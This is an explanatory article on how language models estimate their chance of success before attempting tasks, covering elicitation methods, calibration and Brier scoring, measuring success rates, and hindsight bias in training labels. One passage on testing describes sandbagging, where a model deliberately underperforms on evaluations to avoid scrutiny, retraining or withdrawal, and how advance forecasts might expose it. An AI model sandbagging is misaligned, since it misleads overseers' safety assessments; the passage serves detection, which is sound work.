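# Training models to predict their own success before seeing solutions

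## Basic terms for predicting success in advance

Before it writes any part of a solution, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, can estimate the probability that it will get a task right if someone asks. Researchers have studied such forecasts since at least 2022, and some now train models to make better ones. The forecasts are of practical interest mostly for delegation, because people and software hand more and more work to models, and a failed attempt wastes time or money and sometimes does damage.

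*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their own success by having each one play a software contractor who was offered Python programming jobs one at a time. For each job, the model first stated its likelihood of success as a percentage, then accepted or declined, and wrote code only if it accepted. A correct submission earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Each job was equally likely to be one the model could solve or one it could not. On average, a model would therefore break even if it accepted every job or none, and make 50 cents per offer if it accepted only the jobs it could solve.

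If p is the true probability of success, accepting brings an expected profit of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. More generally, for a reward R and a loss L, accepting is profitable on average when p exceeds L / (R + L). If failure would lose nine times what success would earn, the job is worth accepting only when p is above 0.9. Barkan and colleagues found that the models followed a threshold of this sort quite consistently, and that the threshold was rather cautious, but that the models overestimated their probability of success.

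### Where the chance comes from

Whether a language model answers a query correctly is partly a matter of chance, because of how it generates text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. An unlucky draw early in a proof can commit the rest of the proof to a wrong approach, so the same query can produce a correct response on one run and an incorrect one on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole approach on this variation.

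Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, its results can vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which worked in many steps with tools such as a web browser. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero wherever the provider allowed it, and the agents still succeeded on some runs and failed on others. The variation probably comes from the hardware and its scheduling, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a server does its arithmetic, and that order changes with the load.

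A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at a task, from reading it to submitting the result. An agent's rollout includes every command it runs. A model's success rate on a task is the share of its attempts that would be correct, under fixed settings and a fixed budget. Researchers cannot observe this rate directly, but they can estimate it from repeated attempts. For example, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones.

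Strictly, a forecast of success is a forecast of passing a particular check. For the programming contracts, a submission counted as correct only if it passed every test case. For mathematics, a program usually compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. These checks are sometimes wrong. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), humans re-graded 200 answers and found five errors in the automatic grading, all of them correct mathematical answers rejected because of their formatting. Errors had a larger effect on τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and when Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results noticeably better. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves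 a task and has good reason to be confident looks overconfident.

### Before the work and after it

An advance estimate is the probability of success a model gives after reading a task and before working on it. An after-the-fact estimate is the probability it gives that an answer already produced is correct. Kadavath and colleagues called the first P(IK), for "I know", and the second P(True). *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) expresses the advance estimate as P(c = 1 | x) and the after-the-fact estimate as P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ), where x is the task, z is the model's reasoning, ŷ is its answer and c = 1 means "correct".

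A model's estimate of its chance of success can change after it writes a solution without either estimate being wrong. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming job 60% of the time, and predicts a 0.6 chance of success after reading one. It then writes a function, detects that the function crashes on an empty list, can't find a fix, and lowers its estimate to 0.1. The first estimate covers its attempts at the job in general, while the second covers only this attempt. Someone who must accept or decline the job before work starts has only the first estimate.

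Many current models write out long reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. When asked for its chances of success, such a model can solve the whole problem in the hidden text and then judge its finished answer, so the estimate is no longer made in advance. For this reason, Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero in their single-step tasks. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) describes a prompt for mathematics problems that tries to prevent the model from solving the problem first. The prompt includes the line "If you start solving the problem, you are failing the task", allows only a whole number from 0 to 100 as the reply, and comes with a 256-token output limit.

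### Four ways to obtain a probability

The simplest way to get a model's estimate of its own success is to ask for a number. This requires only text access to the model, and both the contractor experiment and the mathematics prompt rely on it. But the number depends on how one asks. Ghosh and colleagues put the question to five small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) in three formats: a score from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and an offer to answer or pass, with +1 for a correct answer, −2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a pass. The models' replies ranked the questions differently in each format, with rank correlations between pairs of formats of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, which suggests that the formats don't measure the same thing. Of the 15,000 scores, 13,121 were 90 or above. Under the answer-or-pass rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being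 correct is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions they had scored at 90 or above.

A second way to estimate success uses token probabilities. The probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer is a poor guide because it depends on wording as well as correctness. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but have very different probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it was true or false, and reading the probability of the token for "true". Yang and colleagues adapted the method to make estimates in advance by leaving out the proposed answer. They asked whether the model could answer the question correctly, allowed only "Yes" or "No", and used the probability of "Yes" as the estimate.

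One can also estimate the chance of success by sampling several answers and calculating the fraction that match. If seven of ten match, the estimate is 0.7. This requires no answer key, but agreement only approximates correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would get an estimate of 1.0. The method is also an unusual way to predict success in advance, because the model must first answer the question several times.

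The last way is to predict success from the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes while the model reads a task. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict success from these numbers. Yang and colleagues report that running a probe takes less computation than producing a single token, but a probe requires access to the model's activations and a training set of tasks with known outcomes.

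Sources classify these methods differently. For example, *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) counts token probabilities as a form of internal probing. More importantly, the methods are not interchangeable. In the small models that Ghosh and colleagues examined, raw stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with probe estimates from the same model, although the probes predicted whether sampled answers would disagree rather than whether they would be correct. A claim that a model "knows" its chances of success should therefore include the method used to estimate them.

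### Scoring the forecasts

An agent will attempt ten tasks and solve five. Forecaster A assigns every task a 0.5 probability of success. Forecaster B assigns 0.9 to each of the five tasks the agent will solve and 0.7 to each of the others.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the five solved tasks | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Forecast on the five failed tasks | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0 | 0.40 |
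| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks rated 0.8 should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping similar forecasts, taking the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. A's forecasts form a single group with an average of 0.5, and the agent solved half the tasks, so the ECE is 0. B's forecasts form two groups of equal size. The agent solved every task rated 0.9, a gap of 0.1, and none of the tasks rated 0.7, a gap of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.40.

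Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it by pairing every success with every failure, which gives 25 pairs here, and calculating the fraction in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. B ranks all 25 pairs correctly and scores 1. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so B would still score 1 if it gave 0.02 to the successes and 0.01 to the failures.

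The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A is off by 0.5 every time, which gives 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on five tasks and by 0.7 on the other five, and the mean of 0.01 and 0.49 is again 0.25. The score has the useful property that honesty minimises it: a forecaster who believes the chance is p and states s expects a penalty of p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s², which is smallest at s = p. But it mixes two faults into one number. An old result from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues apply to language models, separates them:

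Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the groups. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates lie from the overall success rate, and uncertainty depends only on how many tasks succeed. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0 + 0.25 for A and 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 for B. B sorts the tasks perfectly, but its calibration error cancels the benefit, so both totals are 0.25.

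B's fault is easier to correct than A's. On $1 contracts, B accepts all ten jobs, wins five, loses five and earns nothing. If someone who has seen its record tells it to decline every job it rates at 0.7, it earns $5. Yang and colleagues make this kind of correction to stated probabilities and to the probability of "Yes" with isotonic regression, a fitting method that changes the numbers but never reverses their order. No such adjustment helps A, because its forecasts contain no information about which jobs will succeed.

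Some real forecasts resemble A's. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) because it stayed near the overall success rate. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

ECE also depends on how forecasts are grouped. If all of B's forecasts were in a single group, the average forecast would be 0.8 against a success rate of 0.5, and the ECE would fall from 0.40 to 0.30 with no change in the forecasts. Brier scores also need a baseline for comparison. A constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, but on tasks that a model solves 5% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.05 scores below 0.05 without distinguishing the tasks the model will solve from those it won't.

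### Uses in delegation, abstention and testing

Only an advance estimate of success comes early enough to guide delegation. A company with a fixed amount of compute might want to use it on the queries where extra attempts will help most. Yang and colleagues point out that an after-the-fact estimate is useless here, because obtaining one uses up the compute the company is trying to allocate. An advance estimate is also needed to send hard problems to a stronger, more expensive system before the cheaper one has wasted compute on them.

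Abstaining means declining to attempt a task. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process audio, describes deciding whether to attempt an answer as the natural use of estimates made beforehand. Good discrimination ranks tasks correctly by their chance of success, while good calibration lets a user set the probability below which the model abstains based only on the stakes, without first collecting a record of failures.

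*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the deliberate suppression of demonstrated capability on evaluations. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might do this if it recognised that showing skill in, say, cyberattacks could lead to scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that such underperformance could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

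A tester can compare a model's advance estimate of its success with its actual score. If a model forecasts success on 90 of 100 tasks and solves 30, either the forecast was poor or the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagged). The tester can tell which only by knowing how accurate the model's forecasts normally are. Barkan and colleagues note that a sandbagging model aiming for a particular low score also has to predict which questions it can solve. If it aims for 60 out of 100 and tries to answer only 60 questions correctly, but fails 20 of them by accident, it will score 40.

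## Whether the prediction concerns one answer or a success rate

If a model estimates in advance that it has a 0.6 chance of solving a task, a single failure is weak evidence against the estimate, because a model with that success rate fails four times in ten. Anyone who trains or grades such estimates has to decide whether they should match the result of one attempt or the model's success rate over all the attempts it might have made.

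Yang and colleagues argue for the success rate, which they define as

μ(x, f) = P[C(x, ŷ) = 1], with ŷ drawn from f(· | x)

Here x is the task, f is the model with its sampling settings, ŷ is one sampled answer, and C is the check, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Equivalently, μ is the expected value of C. They call agreement with μ "capability calibration" and contrast it with "response calibration", which is agreement with the correctness of one particular answer. The ideal estimate for a particular answer is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, while the ideal estimate for a task is μ, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

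Capability calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. If a model predicts a success rate of 0.6 for two tasks whose actual rates are 0.2 and 1.0, it will succeed 60% of the time over many attempts split equally between them. It is then perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though each estimate is off by 0.4 for its own task.

### Splitting the squared error

Fix one task with success rate μ and one estimate s. The outcome C is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and C² = C, so the expected squared error against a single outcome is

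E[(s − C)²] = s² − 2sμ + μ = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term on the right is the squared error against the success rate, and the second is the variance of the outcome. Yang and colleagues prove the same identity for the average over a dataset.

If a model's success rate on a task is 0.6 and it predicts 0.6, the squared error against a single outcome is 0.16 when the model succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, which averages to 0.24. The error against the success rate itself is 0, so all of the 0.24 comes from variance in the outcomes. An uninformed estimate of 0.5 would score 0.25 on the same task, only 0.01 worse than the perfect estimate.

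A Brier score computed from one attempt per task is therefore hard to interpret alone. In the earlier example, Forecaster A rated all ten tasks at 0.5, and its forecasts seemed uninformative. If each task had a success rate of 0.5, those forecasts would be perfect, and Forecaster B would have ranked the successes above the failures only by chance.

The variance term does not contain s, so s = μ still gives the lowest expected error, and single verified outcomes can serve as training labels. On a task with a success rate of 0.6, every label is off by at least 0.4, but the labels average 0.6, so training on many of them moves the estimate towards that rate. This holds only if the attempts are fresh and nobody selects them by outcome.

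It also softens the contrast that Yang and colleagues draw. Their proof that the two ideals differ assumes that the response-level estimate can depend on the answer. Because an advance estimate is made before the answer exists, its ideal is μ whether it is scored against single outcomes or against the rate, and the practical difference is noise. Their simulations fit this reading. In six of 21 combinations of model and dataset, scoring against single outcomes could select a different estimator than scoring against measured rates. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the selection changed in 12.3% of simulations on MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and in 6.0% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest.

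### Measuring the rate

If k rollouts give c successes, the measured rate is c / k, and its standard deviation is the square root of μ(1 − μ) / k.

| Rollouts per task | Standard deviation, true rate 0.5 | Standard deviation, true rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a task's success rate. A task with a true rate of 0.5 will have a measured rate of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, about 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.10 in the worst case. Halving that margin would take about 385 samples. When they drew 200 samples and looked at smaller subsets, the Brier scores and the ranking of methods had mostly stabilized by 100 samples.

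Low success rates cause a different problem, because a small set of rollouts often contains no successes. *CoScale-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, uses the fact that N rollouts contain both successes and failures with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the success rate. For p = 0.05 and eight rollouts this is 0.34, and nearly all the remaining 66% of cases are eight straight failures. The measured rate is then 0, and the standard deviation calculated from it is also 0, as if the rate were known exactly. But eight failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 0.31, so a label based on eight rollouts often can't distinguish a hard task from an impossible one.

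Noise in the labels harms grading more than it harms training. A perfect estimate, graded against a rate measured from eight rollouts, still gets an average squared error of 0.031 when the true rate is 0.5. In training, the noise largely averages out over thousands of questions. When Yang and colleagues trained probes on rates from 10 samples per question instead of 100, the Brier score on TriviaQA went from 0.110 to 0.112 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and improved from 0.103 to 0.086 for gpt-oss-20b.

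When a model answers multiple-choice questions directly, without writing out reasoning, its success rate can be measured without sampling. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) use the probability the model gives to the correct option as the success rate. They also compute a consistency score, which is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. The two measures can differ widely. For example, a model that puts 0.97 on one wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three has a consistency of 0.88 and a success rate of 0.01.

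### Several attempts and a shared budget

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. A task with a success rate of 0.3 has a 97% chance of being solved within ten attempts.

Yang and colleagues put three inputs into this formula: the measured rate, the outcome of a single answer, and a probe's advance estimate. They compared the forecasts with actual results on MATH-500. With the measured rate, the mean squared error never exceeded 0.0005. An error this small is close to guaranteed, because the measured rate and the actual result both come from repeated sampling.

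| Model | Single outcome, 1 attempt | Single outcome, 64 attempts | Probe, 1 attempt | Probe, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

A forecast based on a single failed attempt predicts a success rate of 0 for any number of attempts, which is badly wrong for a problem the model solves 30% of the time. The probe's falling error is less impressive than it looks. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence and the probe had identical errors at 64 attempts, probably because both forecasts were near 1 for almost every problem. On AIME, where Qwen3-8B gets only 21% of answers right, the probe's error rose from 0.058 at one attempt to 0.299 at 64, while the forecast based on a single outcome had an error of 0.417.

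One problem is that the formula needs each task's true success rate, while an estimate is usually an average over similar tasks. Suppose a model estimates its success rate at 0.5 on each of two problems, but it always solves one and never solves the other. For ten attempts, the formula gives a 0.999 chance of solving each problem at least once, but the model will solve only one. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, address this by replacing each estimate with a beta distribution over possible rates and averaging the formula over it. They report better agreement with results for up to ten attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one such distribution to a whole dataset, using a few samples per problem. Yang and colleagues present advance estimates as a way to avoid both the sampling and the assumed distribution. Given the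 AIME errors, an imprecise estimator probably still needs to allow for its own uncertainty.

A company can use the same formula to divide a fixed number of samples among questions. After k samples on a question, one more raises its chance of being solved by μ(1 − μ)ᵏ, so the next sample should go to the question where this gain is largest. Suppose there are four samples for two questions with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3. Using two on each gives 0.99 + 0.51 = 1.50 expected solutions, while using one on the easy question and three on the hard one gives 0.90 + 0.66 = 1.56. In tests by Yang and colleagues on MATH-500 and AIME, this rule solved the most questions when it used measured rates. With estimates from probes or stated confidence, it often beat an equal split, and estimators with lower Brier scores generally did better.

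In related work, Jiang and colleagues used a statistical model to choose one of ten language models and one of eight token limits for each of 1,387 mathematics questions before any answer existed. Compared with always using the strongest model at the highest limit, this cut the average cost by 53%, while correct answers fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. The prices were hypothetical, and a fixed random mix that ignored the questions saved 20%. The predictions came from the text of the question, without querying the language models about themselves.

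### Stated confidence against other estimators

Yang and colleagues compared estimators for three models on seven datasets. The scores below are mean squared errors against the measured success rate, so a perfect estimator would score close to 0. SimpleQA contains obscure factual questions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and MMLU and GPQA contain exam questions.

| Dataset | Olmo-3-7B, stated | Olmo-3-7B, probe | Qwen3-8B, stated | Qwen3-8B, probe | gpt-oss-20b, stated | gpt-oss-20b, probe |
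|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.110 | 0.246 | 0.116 | 0.120 | 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | 0.274 | 0.013 | 0.467 | 0.031 | 0.189 | 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| MATH-500 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.019 | 0.022 |
| AIME | 0.213 | 0.109 | 0.409 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.156 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| GPQA | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0.272 | 0.157 | 0.107 | 0.146 |

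The probe beat raw stated confidence on every dataset for the two smaller models, but stated confidence did better on five of seven for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 on SimpleQA, AIME and GPQA. Much of this was due to overconfidence. After isotonic regression, its error fell from 0.409 to 0.133 on AIME and from 0.467 to 0.027 on SimpleQA. The probability of "Yes" did worse than stated confidence on every dataset for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, but better on four of seven for Olmo.

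Some of the low errors reflect low success rates more than predictive skill. Olmo answers only 1.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The probe's error there is 0.013, but its estimates have a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the measured rates. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence on AIME has a rank correlation of 0.72.

That last result may not be a pure advance estimate. The prompt instructed the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number, and it did not forbid solving the problem first. gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, whereas Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning mode off. The gap between them could reflect better self-knowledge or a model having already worked out the answer.

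### What has to be fixed before a rate exists

The f in the definition includes the sampling temperature as well as the model's weights. If a model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, its success rate at temperature 1 is 0.6. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier option, so the rate is 1, and if the probabilities were reversed it would be 0. Lowering the temperature can therefore change the rates on individual questions a lot while the average stays about the same. When Yang and colleagues lowered gpt-oss-20b's temperature from 1.0 to 0.25, its average accuracy on TriviaQA went from 65.1% to 65.7%, but the rates on single questions typically shifted by about 0.14. The ranking of estimators mostly stayed the same.

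Sampling settings have larger effects at extreme temperatures. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) had models look up values hidden in texts of a million tokens. At temperature 1.5, the models found 48% of the values with unrestricted sampling and 73% to 78% under rules that excluded unlikely tokens. Very low temperatures can also reduce accuracy. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B scored 60.6% at temperature zero and 65.0% at 0.6, partly because it got stuck in loops less often at 0.6. Temperature may matter little for ordinary agent tests. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that it had a significant effect for only one model.

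Researchers also have to choose what counts as one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions within a single run, so a forecast for one submission would be far too low for the whole run. Whether an attempt includes tools matters too, because a model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication will rarely make them with a calculator.

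Success is harder to predict under a token budget, because it depends on when the model stops. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response reached 97 after 1,478 tokens, another gave 353 after 3,032, and a third was still testing primes at the limit of 4,096. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, all three would have failed, so the success rate depends on the token limit.

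Agents' success rates can keep rising as their token budget grows into the millions. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed one long simulated attack with fewer than 30 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget. The gain from a larger budget also varies by model. *Claw-Eval* (2026) counts an agent task as solved only if all three runs pass. When it raised the reasoning budget from low to high, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

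A success rate at one budget does not determine the rate at another. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measured success on 57 olympiad problems within one block of 200,000 tokens. They then forecast longer runs by treating each block as an independent attempt with the same success rate q, which gives 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ for K blocks. The forecasts of how many of 171 runs would succeed were typically off by 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. To find out why, they gave the models a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block, while Opus finished 113 within one block and 153 within eight. Opus often needed more compute to turn a good idea into a full proof, and a forecast that included this was off by 2.9.

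A success rate also applies to only one version of a model. In *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude models controlled robots through the same interface, and Sonnet 5 succeeded 24.0% of the time, Opus 5 72.5% and Fable 5.1 75.0%. One can't simply raise old estimates for a newer model, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

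A model's success rate on a problem changes during training. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) keeps a running estimate of this rate for each problem during reinforcement learning, and proves that the error stays bounded if the rate drifts slowly. When Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran this method on a small Qwen model in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, its predictions differed from the observed rates by about 0.40 on average. Some of that gap is noise from the small number of rollouts and from randomness built into the method, but an outcome label collected early in training still describes an earlier version of the model. Labels can become outdated in the same way when the training itself teaches a model to state its chance of success.

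A model working on an open mathematical problem without a set budget has no fixed success rate. With no limit, an attempt that hasn't succeeded is unfinished rather than failed, and Jiang and colleagues treat the eventual correctness of an unfinished answer as unknown. If every further block of work had the same small chance of success, the formula 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ would approach 1 as the work went on. If no proof were within the model's reach, it would stay at 0. A forecast becomes meaningful once it specifies the model, the tools, the token limit and how the proof will be checked. Even then, if there is only enough money for one attempt, nobody can measure the rate by repetition, and the forecast can be compared with only one outcome.

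## How hindsight gets into the training labels

Developers train a model to forecast its own success using labels from attempts that are already over. This raises a worry about hindsight, because an advance estimate may use only the task, while some labels also depend on the solution. A predictor trained on those labels would learn to state, before attempting a task, a number that makes sense only once there is a solution.

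Outcome labels can train a model to predict its own success even though they are made after the solution. The argument so far would rule out all of them, because a checker can't grade an answer that doesn't exist yet. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents in three test environments to state confidence that matched how each episode ended, so every label came after the episode. AUROC across the environments was 0.46 to 0.58 before training and 0.68 to 0.85 afterwards, though part of the gain came from how far along the episode was when the agent gave its estimate.

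The argument needs a condition on what the labels average to. A predictor trained with squared error learns the average label among tasks that look the same to it. For a task x with success rate μ(x), a label L therefore teaches it

μ(x) + b(x), where b(x) = E[L − C | x]

and C is the verified outcome of a fresh attempt. If L is that outcome, b is 0, and the label is noisy but right on average, as the error decomposition showed. If L is somebody's opinion of the solution, or if somebody looked at the solutions before choosing which attempts to keep, b is usually not 0. A hindsight label is a training label for an advance estimate that depends on information available only once a solution exists, in a way that shifts it from the success rate.

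### A model that solves 30 tasks in 100

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that look equally hard from their wording, and solves 30. After each attempt, a developer shows the model its own answer and asks how likely it is to be right. Because the answers look plausible, the model rates each one 80% likely to be right. A predictor that sees only the questions would learn to predict 80% if trained on those ratings, but 30% if trained on the verified outcomes.

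Now suppose the model submits only 50 of its answers and abandons the other attempts because it detects that they have gone wrong. All 30 correct answers are among the 50. If the developer keeps only submitted attempts, 30 of the 50 labels are successes, and the predictor learns a success probability of 0.6, even though a perfect checker produced every label.

| Labels | Estimate learned | Brier score on all 100 tasks | Result on $1 contracts |
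|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ratings of its own answers | 0.8 | 0.46 | accepts all, loses $40 |
| Verified outcomes, submitted attempts only | 0.6 | 0.30 | accepts all, loses $40 |
| Verified outcomes, all attempts | 0.3 | 0.21 | declines all, loses nothing |

The 0.6 is how often a submitted answer is right. That number is useful to someone who has just received a submission, but someone deciding whether to hand over the job needs the 0.3, which counts an abandoned contract as a failure. In general, keeping only some attempts multiplies the success rate by P(kept | correct) / P(kept), which is 1 / 0.5 in this case. If the developer had thrown away half the attempts at random, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 0.3.

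### Ratings and agreement as labels

Verified outcomes cost money, so developers are tempted to label a model's answers with the model's own opinion of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Their system stores a model's past attempts, the confidence it stated for each, and whether it was right. For a new answer, the system finds the 50 most similar attempts, calculates the share that succeeded, and averages that share with a confidence the model restates after reading the record. When the model supplied the right-or-wrong labels, the system did worse than with no outcome labels. The model's labels were wrong in the cases that mattered, where it was confident but mistaken.

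Labels from an independent language model worked much better. This judge agreed with the true grades only 91% of the time, but the system still matched the AUROC of sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would not change the ranking of tasks, which may explain the result. A task with success rate μ would get an average label of 0.91μ + 0.09(1 − μ), so 0.3 would become about 0.34. A model's mistakes about its own work are not random in this way. The system estimates confidence after the answer and retrieves records instead of training on them, so the result applies to advance estimates only by analogy.

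Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They trained a predictor that reads a factual question and outputs a probability before the model answers. In one version, the label was agreement, the share of 20 sampled answers that matched the model's answer at temperature zero. In another, it was the share of answers that a larger model graded as correct against the reference. Both versions used the same network and questions. Agreement is a hindsight label, even though no one rates the answers, because it requires finished answers and can differ from the success rate. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on test questions from the five training datasets and from five new ones.

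| Training labels | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new | ECE, familiar | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, about 560,000 questions | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Verified, 1,000 questions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 verified | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Verified, about 560,000 questions | 0.86 | 0.86 | not listed | not listed |

The averages don't show how much the datasets differ. On TriviaQA, the predictor scored 0.86 with agreement labels and 0.89 with verified ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored 0.54 with agreement labels and 0.84 with verified ones. Agreement hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones there (0.55), presumably because the model often repeats the same wrong answer. If b(x) were the same for every task, it would distort calibration but not the ranking, and a small set of verified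 outcomes could correct it. When b(x) varies between tasks, the ranking suffers too. Ni and colleagues recovered most of the loss with 1,000 verified questions (third row), so a developer can use easily collected hindsight labels for most of the training if verified outcomes come last.

### When an after-the-fact estimate makes a good label

Estimates made after the answer have no shift if the judge gives each answer its true probability of being correct, based on what the judge can see. On the 100 tasks above, such a judge might rate a quarter of the answers 0.9 and the rest 0.1. The average is 0.3, the same as for verified outcomes, but the variance is 0.12 instead of 0.21, so the ratings would be better labels than the outcomes. However, the ratings have to be right on average for every kind of task the predictor can tell apart, not just over the whole dataset.

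*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) built something close to this judge. For each of five open models, Kale trained a probe on the activations after an answer to predict whether the answer was correct, using verified outcomes. He then trained a second predictor to match the first probe's output using only the activations from before the answer. Compared with training a probe on those earlier activations to predict outcomes directly, this raised AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731 on factual questions, from 0.628 to 0.696 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.652 on mathematics.

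This looks like a counterexample to the worry about hindsight, since labels that depended on the answer beat plain outcomes. But the first probe learned from verified outcomes, so its ratings should average close to the success rate, and by the definition above they are hardly hindsight labels. The comparison also changed the fitting method along with the labels. Kale used logistic regression for the outcomes and ridge regression (a penalised linear fit) for the probe's ratings. A separate test of each method gives these calibration errors:

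| Fitting method | Labels | ECE, factual | ECE, logic | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Verified outcomes | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.275 |
| Logistic | Probe's ratings | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.297 |
| Ridge | Verified outcomes | 0.220 | 0.308 | 0.331 |
| Ridge | Probe's ratings | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.250 |

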